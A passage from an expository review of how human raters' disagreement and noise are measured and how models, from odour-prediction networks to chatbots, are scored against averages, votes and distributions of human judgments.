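For labels such as "toxic" and "not toxic", researchers need a slightly different calculation. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, define a rater's primary label as the answer that person would give most often if they judged the same item many times without remembering earlier answers. Let *p* be the chance that any one answer is not the primary label. Two answers from the same person differ when exactly one of them is a slip, so

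chance of self-contradiction = 2*p*(1 − *p*).

Gordon and colleagues applied this to a collection of 1.8 million online comments, which included 100,696 repeat labels. For comments that 55% to 60% of raters called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives a *p* of about 0.176. If *q* is the share of raters whose primary label is "toxic", then

observed share = *q*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)*p*.

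When 60% of the labels are "toxic", *q* is about 65%. Removing the noise therefore turns a 60–40 split into roughly 65–35, so most of the disagreement remains. If people had contradicted themselves 48% of the time, *p* would be 0.4, and the same 60–40 split could occur even if everyone's primary label were "toxic".

The researchers then scored models against the estimated primary labels instead of the majority's answer. They used ROC AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. Guessing gives 0.5. The score of a model with a popular design fell from 0.973 to 0.726, and that of a hypothetical model that always gives the majority's answer fell from 1 to 0.734. The hypothetical model scored 0.697 against the raw labels, which include the noise, so by this estimate noise explains only a small part of its drop from 1.

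Gordon and colleagues are right that no model could achieve higher accuracy than the imaginary model, but they are wrong to say the same of its ROC AUC. A model can improve its ROC AUC by scoring a comment that 40% of people call toxic above one that nobody does, whereas the imaginary model treats both as "not toxic". The real model's ROC AUC of 0.726 is therefore not necessarily close to the best possible score.

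A test of the method used 577 comments that at least one person had labelled three or more times, with each person's most common answer as their primary label. The correction was then applied to a version of the data with only one label per person. This brought the imaginary model's accuracy 27% closer to its accuracy on the primary labels and its ROC AUC 36% closer, leaving most of the gap in both.

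One weakness is that the method uses the same *p* for everyone who judges similar comments. Suppose half the raters never slip and the other half answer at random. Across both groups, raters contradict themselves 25% of the time on average, and the formula gives a *p* of about 15%, though the true average *p* is 25%. In the 577-comment test the estimate was close to the observed rate (11% against 10%), so this problem may have been small there. Another weakness is that the method assigns a single primary label even to raters who would accept either answer.

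For datasets without repeat labels, Gordon and colleagues instead predict each rater's labels from patterns across all the raters and treat the wrong predictions as slips. On a dataset of web pages rated for adult content, this gave a *p* of 22.6%, compared with 5.4% from actual repeat labels. The researchers acknowledge that the method works poorly when a rater holds a lasting view that few others share, because it counts that view as noise. Repeat labels are most useful for finding these individual disagreements.

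### Newer checks on raters' consistency

Raters in Abercrombie and colleagues' study labelled the same texts twice, two weeks apart, and contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time. The share of answers that were slips is smaller, because a slip on either occasion produces a contradiction. For a yes-or-no question, Gordon and colleagues' formula would give a share of about 15%.

Some researchers use self-consistency to judge the quality of raters' work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) studies people who compare AI models' answers and say which they prefer. It proposes checking a person's choice against the one they make when asked again, instead of against an expert's. In its tests, this usually worked better than comparing with experts, especially where people's preferences were almost evenly split. That makes sense, because a careful rater will often disagree with an expert about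 such answers.

A rater who always chooses the answer on the left would also pass this check if the answers stayed in the same positions. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) avoids this problem by having people rate how similar two AI responses are on a five-point scale, then showing them some of the pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed.

| What people compared | Correlation between raters | Ratings repeated exactly |
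|---|---|---|
| Form | 0.69 | 18 of 24 |
| Overall similarity | 0.47 | 16 of 24 |
| Meaning | 0.45 | 19 of 24 |

All the other repeats were within one point of the original rating. People agreed with one another least about meaning but repeated their own ratings of it most often, as they would if they had different but stable ideas of what counts as the same meaning. The evidence is thin, though, because 16 exact matches in 24 repeats is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 47% to 82%. Exact matches are also more likely if most pairs get the same score.

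For images, *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) reports an average correlation of 0.79 between the same person's first and second scores and 0.67 between different people's scores. By the same arithmetic as for smell, about 67% of the variation is shared, 12% is stable disagreement and 21% is noise. These shares are rough because only five people repeated their scores, on 60 images each. Stable disagreement seems to account for much less of the variation here than in the New Yorkers' intensity ratings, even though the images were ambiguous.

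Counting exact matches can also exaggerate how much a person's judgment has changed. Shvets's expert labelled the same Sumerian myths several times, assigning much the same sequence of story functions each time but often starting a function one step earlier or later. In one myth this happened 30 times, against 12 expected by chance. A line-by-line comparison counts every line between the two starting points as a changed label, even though the expert's reading of the story had barely changed.

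Shvets also had AI models label the myths repeatedly. Their labels were much more consistent than the expert's, with agreement between 0.50 and 0.85, compared with at most 0.29 for the expert. However, the models' runs were almost simultaneous, while the expert's were at least five weeks apart. Shvets suggests that unusually stable labels could reveal that a supposedly human rater had used an AI model. This remains a hypothesis because the comparison included only one person, but it is a reason to be careful with repeat ratings collected online. A rater who pastes every item into the same chatbot could appear to have stable opinions.

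## Scoring a model against an average or a majority vote

Aggregate scoring compares a model's prediction with one value per item, and researchers have to choose which value. If five people rate a perfume 90, 85, 80, 20 and 10 out of 100, the mean is 57, the median is 80, and the majority finds it pleasant. A model that predicts 60 is 3 points from the mean but 20 points from the median. None of these values shows that two of the five people strongly dislike the perfume.

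### Giving reliable raters more weight

A majority vote counts a careless rater as much as a careful one. Dawid and Skene's method, which alternates between estimating the correct labels and estimating each rater's error rates, is meant to fix this. For each item, it calculates

chance that *k* is correct ∝ (share of all items whose answer is *k*) × (product over raters of the chance that each would give the answer they gave if *k* were correct).

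The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose "floral" and "not floral" are equally common answers. One rater, who is right 90% of the time, calls a perfume floral, and three raters who are each right 60% of the time say it isn't. The odds in favour of "floral" are

(0.9/0.1) / (0.6/0.4)³ = 9 / 3.375 ≈ 2.7,

which is a probability of about 73%. The one good rater outvotes the three poor ones, which is sensible if the three are guessing much of the time.

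The formula assumes that each item has one correct answer and that raters make their mistakes independently. Both assumptions fail when raters differ in what they can smell. Suppose ten people judge 100 products. Everyone agrees that 25 are floral and 25 are not. The other 50 get their scent from β-ionone, which six of the raters find floral and four can barely smell. If the method starts from the majority's answers, it labels all 50 floral with near certainty and estimates that the four raters miss two-thirds of the floral products. A simple vote count would have preserved the 6–4 split.

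If the numbers are reversed, so that four raters can smell β-ionone and six can't (close to the proportions in East Asia), the method classifies the 50 products as not floral. It also estimates that the four people who smell violets wrongly call two-thirds of the non-floral products floral. The same person would count as reliable in the first group and unreliable in the second.

Before giving any rater less weight, a researcher can use repeat ratings to check which low-scoring raters are inconsistent and which hold a steady minority view.

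### When one answer per item is enough

A single value per item loses little information if most of the disagreement is noise, as in the ambiguous-image ratings. It loses much more when stable disagreement is large, as in the New Yorkers' ratings of odour intensity.

An average can also be the right target when people disagree strongly, if the decision depends on the average. A hotel choosing a single scent for its lobby might reasonably pick the one with the highest mean rating. But a gas company choosing an odorant to warn people of leaks needs one that nearly everyone can smell, and a high average intensity could hide the fact that a few people smell nothing.

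The average also has to come from the people whose judgments the model is meant to predict. *A dataset of laymen olfactory perception for 74 mono-molecular odors* (Bierling, Croy and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings from mostly young German participants with those that Keller and Vosshall had collected in New York. For the 56 odours that both studies used, the rank correlation between the two sets of averages was 0.68 for pleasantness, 0.58 for familiarity and 0.37 for edibility. For "warm" it was −0.07, so a model that perfectly predicted the New York averages would be useless for predicting the German ones.

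Some of the gap comes from the studies' methods. The correlation for intensity was only 0.28, but the German team had diluted its odours to make them about equally strong, which left few real differences in intensity to rate. Differences in concentration between the studies could also have affected the pleasantness ratings. Still, the correlation of 0.68 for pleasantness is low enough that we should be cautious about treating either set of averages as the true pleasantness of these molecules.

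### The Principal Odor Map and "human-level" smell

The best-known claim that an AI model can describe smells as well as a person rests on an average. *A Principal Odor Map Unifies Diverse Tasks in Human Olfactory Perception* (Lee, Mayhew and colleagues, 2022; published in *Science* in 2023) describes a neural network trained on about 5,000 molecules that fragrance databases had labelled with words such as "creamy" and "grassy". The network predicts which words apply to a molecule from its atoms and bonds. The "map" is the network's internal representation, in which molecules that smell alike lie close together.

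To test the network, the researchers chose 400 odorants that were new to it and recruited a panel to smell them. They taught candidates a list of 55 words, using a reference smell and picture for each, and then had them rate 20 common odorants. They invited only candidates whose repeat ratings correlated above 0.35 with their first ones and who chose reasonable words for familiar smells. At least 15 panelists then rated each new odorant twice.

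The panel's average ratings had a retest correlation of 0.80, which is evidence that the same panel would give similar averages again, though another panel might not. The requirement to choose reasonable words may have excluded people who perceive common smells unusually.

Lee and colleagues dropped 80 odorants, mostly because they were too faint or possibly contaminated, and compared the network's predictions with the panel's average profile for the other 320. For 53% of these, the network came closer to the average than the median panelist did. A random forest, an older kind of model, did so for 41% when trained on the same data. The panelists seem to have had a small advantage, since the average included their own ratings. They could also smell the odorants, while the network had only the molecular structures.

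This was an impressive result, but a model can beat a typical panelist at predicting the average without any information about how individuals differ. In the perfume company's imaginary study, people's stable views of an odour had a standard deviation of 20 points around the average, and noise had a standard deviation of 15, so a single rating was typically 25 points from the average. Suppose a model predicts the average with a typical error of 15 points. If the errors are bell-shaped, the model will be closer to the average than a randomly chosen person about 66% of the time. The table shows the results when the target is Ann's next rating instead.

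| Prediction | Typical error against the average | Typical error against Ann's next rating |
|---|---|---|
| One rating by Ben | 25 | 35 |
| The model | 15 | 29 |
| The exact average | 0 | 25 |
| One earlier rating by Ann | 25 | 21 |

Ann's earlier rating is the best predictor of her opinion, even though it predicts the average poorly. The model predicts the average better than Ann or Ben does because it leaves out their quirks, so the company can't use it to predict which of them will buy the perfume.

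"Human-level" here means that the model's description is about as close to the panel's average as one panelist's is. That is a modest standard for replacing a panel. If one person's rating is typically 25 points from the average, the mean of two people's ratings is about 18 points from it, and the mean of 15 is about 6. A company that replaces its panel with a model at this level gets roughly the accuracy of one panelist, but it gets descriptions immediately, even for molecules that nobody has made yet.

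Mascart, Tran and colleagues set a different standard for matching human quality in a recent paper, *Grounding olfactory perception in language*. They compared written descriptions of the same molecule in different fragrance databases and proposed that a model matches human quality when its descriptions resemble a person's as closely as two people's descriptions resemble each other. On a measure of shared wording, two people's descriptions scored 59 on average, and those from an earlier structure-based model scored 46. The researchers judged their new model comparable to humans.

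Under this standard, a model passes if it is no further from Ann than Ben is, which is 35 points in the table. The exact average is 25 points from Ann, so a model that gave everyone the average would pass easily. A safe description such as "sweet, slightly fruity" could do well for similar reasons. A model can meet either standard without any information about a particular person.

An average also can't correct a mistake that affects the whole panel. Lee and colleagues chemically checked 50 of their samples to find out what was producing the smell. It came from the named molecule in 12 samples, from both the molecule and contaminants in 16, and from contaminants alone in 18. They couldn't determine the cause in the other four. The panel called one sample buttery and sweet because it contained diacetyl, which is well known for its buttery smell. Adding fifteen more panelists would have made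 the average look even more reliable without correcting the mistake, because they would have smelled the diacetyl too.

The network beat the median panelist for 32 of the 55 words and fell below the human range only for "musk". The panelists often disagreed about musk themselves, and Lee and colleagues suggest that genetic differences may be one reason.

### How often would a person match the benchmark's key?

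The language models that Makri and colleagues tested picked the molecule with the higher mean pleasantness in 70% to 75% of the 175 pairs, but the researchers didn't compare them with individual people. A rough comparison is possible by estimating how often one person would rate the two molecules in the same order as the averages. If ratings of both are bell-shaped with the same standard deviation (SD), and a person's two ratings are independent, then

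chance of matching the key = Φ(gap / (√2 × SD)),

where the gap is the difference between the two means and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The √2 is there because both ratings vary.

The table uses an SD of 25 points on the 100-point scale, which is an assumption, and 29 as a check.

| Gap between the two means | Chance of a match, SD 25 | Chance of a match, SD 29 |
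|---|---|---|
| 10 points (the minimum) | 61% | 60% |
| 20 points | 71% | 69% |
| 30 points | 80% | 77% |
| 50 points | 92% | 89% |

Published figures suggest that a standard deviation of 25 points is about right. *Repeated exposure to odors induces affective habituation of perception and sniffing* reports 25.2 for both anise and chocolate, though the researchers picked those smells because people disagree about them. *Cross-modal impacts of olfactory perception and individual differences in emotional responses* gives figures equivalent to 23 to 26 points for vanilla, rose, lavender and lemon. Bierling and colleagues' comparisons between groups imply about 29 for 4-decanolide, one of two odorants that all their participants smelled.

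The independence assumption probably makes people look slightly worse than they are. Someone who rates everything high will rate both molecules high, and this habit cancels out when the two ratings are compared. If the correlation between a person's two ratings were 0.2, the chance of a match at a 30-point gap would rise from 80% to 83%.

With an SD of 25, a person would match the key 70% to 75% of the time when the gap is about 19 to 24 points. So the models do better than a typical person if most of the benchmark's pairs are closer together than that, and worse if most are further apart. Keller and Vosshall published every participant's ratings, so anyone could settle this by counting how many participants rated each pair in the same order as the key.

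The models could be better than most people at this task and still be rather poor at predicting averages, which is what the task measures. Unlike an individual, a model that predicted the averages exactly would get every pair right. Even the average of five people's ratings would match the key for about 74% of pairs with a 10-point gap and 97% of pairs with a 30-point gap.

The 21 model configurations agreed with each other more than one would expect of 21 different people. They all got the same 104 pairs right and the same 25 wrong. Even for a pair with a 50-point gap, where each person has a 92% chance of matching the key, 21 independent people would all match it only about 17% of the time. The models seem to draw on much the same knowledge, so their agreement adds little evidence that an answer is right.

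This also makes the scores nearly useless for ranking the models. The best and worst differed by only eight pairs. Llama 3.3 70B, which came last on the benchmark overall, scored 72.0% on pleasantness, the same as GPT-5.2 Pro, one of the strongest models in the test. Newer models have since replaced both, but unless they break this pattern, a lead of a few pairs will be weak evidence that one model is better than another.

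The 25 pairs that every model got wrong could reflect a shared misconception about smells or a problem with the answer key. Makri and colleagues asked which of two named molecules is likely to smell more pleasant to humans, without giving their concentrations. A smell that is pleasant when faint can be unpleasant when strong, so some of these questions may not have a fixed answer, even when people's judgments are averaged.

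Averages can also shift from one group of raters to another. In Bierling and colleagues' study, one group of over 100 people gave 4-decanolide a mean pleasantness of 49.6, and two other groups gave it 61.8. The procedure was the same, but the people and the other odours in their test kits were different. This 12.2-point difference was the widest among the nine groups, so it overstates how much averages usually vary, but it is larger than the 10-point gap that the benchmark treats as enough to make one molecule the correct answer.

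Scoring a model only on which of two molecules it chooses doesn't show how accurately it judged the difference between them. For one pair, people's mean pleasantness ratings were 79.2 for ethyl hexanoate and 29.7 for 2-hydroxybenzaldehyde. OpenAI's o3 estimated 85 and 35, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated 90 and 65. Both got the point for choosing ethyl hexanoate, although Gemini rated 2-hydroxybenzaldehyde, which people disliked, as fairly pleasant. Across all pairs, the best models' estimates correlated with the human averages at about 0.60, compared with 0.71 for the specialised models in the DREAM contest, which used a different selection of molecules.

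The models generally did better when given a molecule's name than when given its structure as a string of characters. The difference averaged about seven percentage points across the benchmark, and was among the largest on the pleasantness task. Makri and colleagues infer that the models rely mostly on associations with words. For example, a model's training text may have included statements that ethyl hexanoate smells of fruit and that people like fruit.

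The researchers list other limitations besides the missing individual and cultural differences. Fixed answer options can undervalue a partly correct description, and small changes to the prompt or answer format can affect the scores. They say accuracy should be read as agreement with established labels, not as evidence that a model understands how smell works.

### Ranking models by votes

Instead of rating each answer on a scale, people can compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena have ranked chatbots this way. To turn the votes into a ranking, researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a single score. If A's score is *a* and B's is *b*, then

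chance that A beats B = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

The fitting procedure searches for scores that make each competitor's expected number of wins equal to its actual number. This works well if the competitors have one underlying order that people sometimes misjudge, but it can go wrong when groups of people want different things.

Suppose 300 voters in three equal groups compare models A, B and C. The first group prefers A to B and B to C, the second prefers B to C and C to A, and the third prefers C to A and A to B. If everyone votes on every pair, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 200 votes to 100. Each model wins 300 of its 600 votes, so Bradley–Terry gives all three the same score and predicts that every contest will be a tie, even though the actual margin is two to one. Collecting more votes won't help, because the problem is using one score per model.

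A reader who sees only the scores might think that people can't tell the three models apart. Comparing the predicted results with the actual ones would reveal the mistake, because the prediction is 50% for every pair but the winner actually gets 67%.

The ranking also depends on which models are included and how often each pair is compared. Without C, A ranks above B. If all three are included but voters compare A with B twice as often as either of the other pairs, A ranks first, C second and B last, even though no voter's preferences have changed.

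*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when voters differ, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to their votes puts the options in the same order as the Borda count, provided there are unlimited votes and every pair is compared equally often. The Borda count gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option, so the winner has the highest average share of votes against all the others. The result also applies to the usual way of training chatbots on human preferences, which fits a Bradley–Terry model to raters' choices and then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

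The Borda winner can lose a direct vote to another model and also have a lower average rating than that model. In this example, 60 people like model A's answers much more than the others, and 40 people like them least.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking among the 60 people (0 to 10) | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Liking among the 40 people (0 to 10) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average liking | 6 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Average share of votes won | 60% | 70% | 20% |

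A beats both B and C by 60 votes to 40 and has by far the highest average liking. Yet Bradley–Terry ranks B first, because all 100 people prefer B to C. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the procedure can get the order wrong even when the majority agrees with the average on every pair.

Votes also don't measure how much people care. The researchers describe a chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from seeing this information and 20% gain 20 points, showing it raises the average benefit by 3.2 points. But users would vote against showing it by 80 to 20, so a model trained on the votes would learn to leave it out.

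Siththaranjan and colleagues also find that the procedure ranks options by average liking if people's departures from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every option, apart from some unusual distributions. Ordinary rater noise may come close to meeting these conditions, but stable disagreement often doesn't, because some options divide people much more than others.

They also prove that no method can always recover the order of average liking from votes alone, however many votes there are. A researcher who needs that order has to ask people how much they like each option. But people use rating scales differently. Li and colleagues found that one of the DREAM raters often rated intensity at 100 while another mostly stayed around 50. People who spread their ratings widely have more influence on the order of the means than those who stay near the middle, whereas in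 a vote each person's choice counts equally.

People can also sometimes get their way under the Borda count by lying about their preferences. If the 60 people who prefer A claimed to like C more than B, B's average share of the vote would fall from 70% to 40%, and A would win. Paid raters may have little reason to do this, but a company's supporters voting on a public leaderboard might.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also found effects of combining different standards in real data, using a public collection of comparisons between chatbot answers. Raters had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained scoring models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained only on the harmlessness half scored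 the harmful answer above a safe one for 3.7% of the prompts, compared with 25.1% for the model trained on both halves.

To detect such mixtures, the researchers also trained models that estimate a mean and a spread for each answer's score. They calculated the share of the total variation in scores that came from differences between answers. In one version, this share was 89% for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. A low share is a warning that one score per answer may obscure inconsistency in the votes. It doesn't show that a mixture is the cause, because a rater who wavers between two answers also produces inconsistent votes.

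## Scoring a model against the spread of answers

In distributional scoring, the researcher compares a model's predicted shares with a soft label, which gives the share of raters who chose each answer. If six of ten raters call a scent floral, the soft label is 60% "floral" and 40% "not floral", while the hard label is "floral". Researchers can use several metrics for this comparison, and the choice of metric can change which model scores best.

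### One split and three models

Suppose half the raters give a perfume 2 on a 7-point scale and the other half give it 6. Model A predicts that everyone will answer 4. Model B predicts that all seven answers will be equally common. Model C predicts that 80% will answer 2 and 20% will answer 6.

If *p* is the raters' share for an answer and *q* is the model's, then

cross-entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *q*.

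Cross-entropy is the average penalty a model receives across raters' answers. The penalty for each answer is 1 bit if the model predicted that 50% of raters would give it, 2 bits if it predicted 25%, and infinite if it predicted 0%. Even a perfect prediction averages 1 bit when raters split 50–50, so cross-entropy is higher on divisive items however good the model is.

Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing the raters and the model with the average of the two, *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2:

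Jensen–Shannon divergence = ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*).

It runs from 0 bits, when the shares are identical, to 1 bit, when the model and the raters have no answer in common.

For Wasserstein distance, imagine the model's shares as piles of sand along the scale. The distance is the least work needed to rearrange them into the raters' piles, where moving all the sand by one point counts as 1. If *P*ₖ and *Q*ₖ are the raters' and the model's shares for all answers up to *k*, then

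Wasserstein distance = Σ |*P*ₖ − *Q*ₖ|.

| | A: all on 4 | B: equal shares | C: 80% on 2, 20% on 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the mean | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Wasserstein distance | 2 | 0.86 | 1.2 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence (bits) | 1 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| Cross-entropy (bits, best possible 1) | infinite | 2.81 | 1.32 |

A and B tie on the mean, B has the lowest Wasserstein distance, and C scores best on the other two measures. C puts its probability on the right two answers but in the wrong proportions, so 30% of it has to move four points to match the raters. B spreads its probability along the whole scale, so most of it is near one of the raters' answers.

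Of the three distributional metrics, only Wasserstein distance respects the order of the scale. A model that splits evenly between 3 and 5 is one point off for everybody, so its Wasserstein distance is 1, half of A's. Its Jensen–Shannon divergence is 1 bit, the same as A's, because neither model puts anything on 2 or 6.

### Choosing a metric

Jensen–Shannon divergence and cross-entropy suit categories with no order, such as "fruity" and "smoky". So does Manhattan distance, which is called total variation in Google's simulation. (Many researchers halve it so that it runs from 0 to 1.) For a rating scale, Wasserstein distance is usually better because it penalizes near misses less than larger ones, though it treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5.

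But B's win shows a weakness in the score, because B puts 43% of its answers on 3, 4 and 5, which no rater chose. A company that wants to know whether its perfume divides people would learn more from C. If a decision depends on one number, the simplest approach is to score the models on that number. Half the raters gave the perfume 5 or more, and the models predicted 0%, 43% and 20%, so B, at 43%, is the best guide to how many people like it.

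Flat predictions can also do well in real studies. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, use an alignment score that many studies of opinion surveys share:

alignment = 1 − Wasserstein distance / (number of answers − 1).

Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey by how well OLMo-3.1-32B's answers matched those of their respondents. Mongolia came second, although the model had been trained on almost no Mongolian text. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Mongolia's answers being spread almost evenly over the options. In the perfume example, B would get a high alignment of 0.86, even though it may have no information about perfume. Researchers should therefore report, alongside the model's score, the score for giving every option an equal share.

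Ruiz and colleagues chose the metric for each question based on how well raters agreed. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For questions that reached 0.667, they scored models against the majority vote. For the rest, they used squared error and Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is a sensible rule, but a low alpha can come from careless raters as well as from genuine disagreement.

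### Two camps or one wavering group

A 50–50 split can mean that half the raters always answer 2 and half always answer 6, or that every rater answers 2 on some days and 6 on others. The soft label is the same in both cases, so a model gets the same score. The difference matters a lot to a shop, because it could learn which customers always answer 2, but only if the raters are split into fixed groups. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction between rater-level and item-level variation in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*.

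Repeat ratings can separate the two cases. People's confidence in their answers is also a clue, and it is easier to collect. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, had five people judge whether each of 225 statements followed from a sentence, contradicted it, or neither, and rate their confidence from 1 to 6. Average confidence was 5.39 when all five agreed and 4.67 when they split three to two. People were somewhat less sure about the divisive items, but they weren't just guessing. This suggests they fell into camps, though a person can be confident and still answer differently the next time.

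### Copying the noise

The raw spread of ratings includes rater noise, so a model that matches it exactly has copied the noise too. In the perfume company's imaginary study, stable views of an odour had a standard deviation of 20 points, which noise widened to 25. If both spreads are bell-shaped, a model that predicts the stable views perfectly has a Wasserstein distance of about 4 points from the raw ratings, while a model that has copied the noise gets 0, the best possible score.

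Copying the noise is fine for predicting the next survey, which will be noisy too, but it overstates how many people have a lasting dislike of the scent. If the average rating is 50, about 12% of raw ratings would fall below 20, but only 7% of people's stable views would. A company with repeat ratings can estimate the spread of stable views and score models against that.

### What a few raters can show

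Suppose the whole population is split evenly between 2 and 6, but a benchmark has only a few randomly chosen raters for each item. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance each model would get.

| Raters per item | Perfect prediction | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.29 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 2.00 | 1.18 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 2.00 | 0.93 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 2.00 | 0.86 | 1.20 |

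With one rater, A scores as well as a perfect prediction, even though nobody gives the answer A predicts. With five raters, a perfect prediction still looks quite wrong.

Some metrics can favour the wrong prediction. If 70% of people find a scent floral and five raters judge it, a model that predicts 80% gets a slightly lower, and so better, average Manhattan distance than one that predicts the true 70% (0.33 against 0.35). With cross-entropy and squared error, the true shares get the best average score however few raters there are, which is a good reason to report one of these metrics when ratings are scarce.

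Large surveys already provide good estimates of the spread of human answers to the questions they ask. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tests models on a sample of about 100 respondents per question but takes the human share for each answer from the full surveys.

### ChaosNLI and its 100 raters per item

*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, which has 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items. Most items are sentence pairs from two older datasets, SNLI and MNLI, on which only three of the five original raters had agreed. The new labels changed the majority answer for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs.

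In one pair, the first sentence describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones. Three of the first five raters thought it followed that she was listening to music, but 93 of the next 100 thought this was neither implied nor ruled out. If only 7% of people think it follows, three of five raters would agree with them in about one in 300 such pairs. Nie and colleagues chose the pairs that had split the first five raters, so flukes like this are overrepresented.

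They then compared the share of raters who chose each label with the probability that language models of the time gave it. They measured the difference with Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of Jensen–Shannon divergence, so a distance of 0.30 is a divergence of 0.09. To see what score was realistic, they collected 100 more labels from new people for each of 200 items in each part of the dataset.

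| Compared with the first 100 raters | SNLI pairs | MNLI pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 new raters | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Nine language models | 0.22 to 0.24 | 0.31 to 0.32 |
| Equal shares for every label | 0.38 | 0.30 |

On the MNLI pairs, every model predicted the spread of raters' answers slightly worse than a baseline that gave each label an equal share. The most accurate model, RoBERTa-large, matched the majority on 64% of pairs. BERT-base matched the majority on only 56% but came slightly closer to the raters' shares, so a model's accuracy was a poor guide to how well it predicted the spread.

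### A perfect prediction that looks miscalibrated

A model is well calibrated if the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. Researchers usually measure this with expected calibration error. They group predictions by probability, measure the gap between the model's probabilities and its accuracy in each group, and average the gaps.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, showed that treating the majority vote as the right answer can make a model that predicts the raters' shares exactly look badly calibrated. On items that split 75–25, such a model gives the majority's answer a probability of 75%, but that answer counts as correct every time, so the model seems underconfident by 25 points. On ChaosNLI's SNLI pairs, such a model had a calibration error of 0.25, while an ordinary RoBERTa model had 0.14.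 Temperature scaling, a standard adjustment that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme, reduced RoBERTa's error to 0.03.

The majority vote causes the problem. If the researcher instead checked each prediction against the answer of a randomly chosen rater, the perfect model would be right 75% of the time on those items, as it should be.

Baan and colleagues propose scoring each item separately, for example by half the Manhattan distance between the model's shares and the raters'. On this measure, temperature scaling improved RoBERTa only from 0.26 to 0.22, and RoBERTa predicted fewer items almost exactly. They call the measure a proper scoring rule, meaning that an honest prediction gets the best score. This is true if the raters' shares are known exactly, but not if there are only a handful of raters, as the floral example shows.

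To set a realistic target, they drew 20 of each item's 100 votes and scored those against all 100. The samples came far closer to the full set than either version of RoBERTa did. This target is a little too strict because the 20 votes are among the 100, which makes their typical error about a fifth smaller than that of 20 new people.

### The 2025 Learning With Disagreements task

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which 15 teams submitted predictions. Teams predicted soft labels in one track and each rater's own answers in another. Earlier editions had used cross-entropy, but the organisers replaced it with Manhattan distance for categories and Wasserstein distance for rating scales because research had found that cross-entropy behaves counterintuitively.

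The competition had four datasets:

- 7,036 replies rated for sarcasm from 1 to 6, by four to six people each
- 18,778 online exchanges in nine languages, labelled ironic or not by about five people each
- 500 pairs of questions, which the same four people rated from −5 to 5 for how nearly they mean the same thing
- 500 pairs of sentences from Weber-Genzel and colleagues' study, with the labels that raters gave before reviewing them

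The table shows the three teams that ranked highest overall and two simple baselines. Lower is better.

| | Sarcasm | Irony | Same meaning | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.75 | 0.42 | 1.20 | 0.45 |
| DeMeVa | 0.79 | 0.47 | 1.12 | 0.38 |
| twinhter | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.23 |
| The most common spread for every item | 1.17 | 0.52 | 3.23 | 0.60 |
| Random shares | 1.54 | 0.69 | 3.35 | 0.68 |

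Opt-ICL and DeMeVa gave large language models examples of each rater's earlier answers, while twinhter trained a smaller model on pairs of texts and raters.

The winner on the irony task was probably closer to the best possible score than its distance of 0.42 makes it seem. That distance means that its predicted share of "ironic" answers was off by 21 points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline. With five raters per item, even a perfect prediction of how people in general divide would have an average distance of about 0.38 on a 50–50 item and 0.24 on a 90–10 item.

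That limit applies to predicting people in general, but the teams could predict specific raters, which is easier. Every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, and all three teams predicted each rater's answer and then combined the predictions into a soft label. Their scores therefore partly reflect what their systems had learned about those raters. Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that the task didn't test how well the systems handle new raters.

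Another possible cause of the large gains on the last two datasets is that the three teams used the raters' written explanations of their labels. An explanation such as "the second question is about something else" nearly reveals the rating, and a company predicting reactions to a new perfume would have no such explanations.

### A model's doubt and people's disagreement

A model might give "pleasant" a probability of 50% for androstenone because it has learned that people are divided, or because it has learned nothing about androstenone and is uncertain whether everyone likes it or nobody does. Model B's equal shares could reflect either an estimate of how people divide or uncertainty about the answer, and no metric computed only from the shares can distinguish the two.

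A model can also predict the majority label correctly but misjudge how much people disagree. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an item on which 60% of people choose one label and 40% the other. A model that gives the majority label a probability of 100% is right, and perfectly calibrated by the usual measure, but its estimate of disagreement leaves out the 40% who chose the other label.

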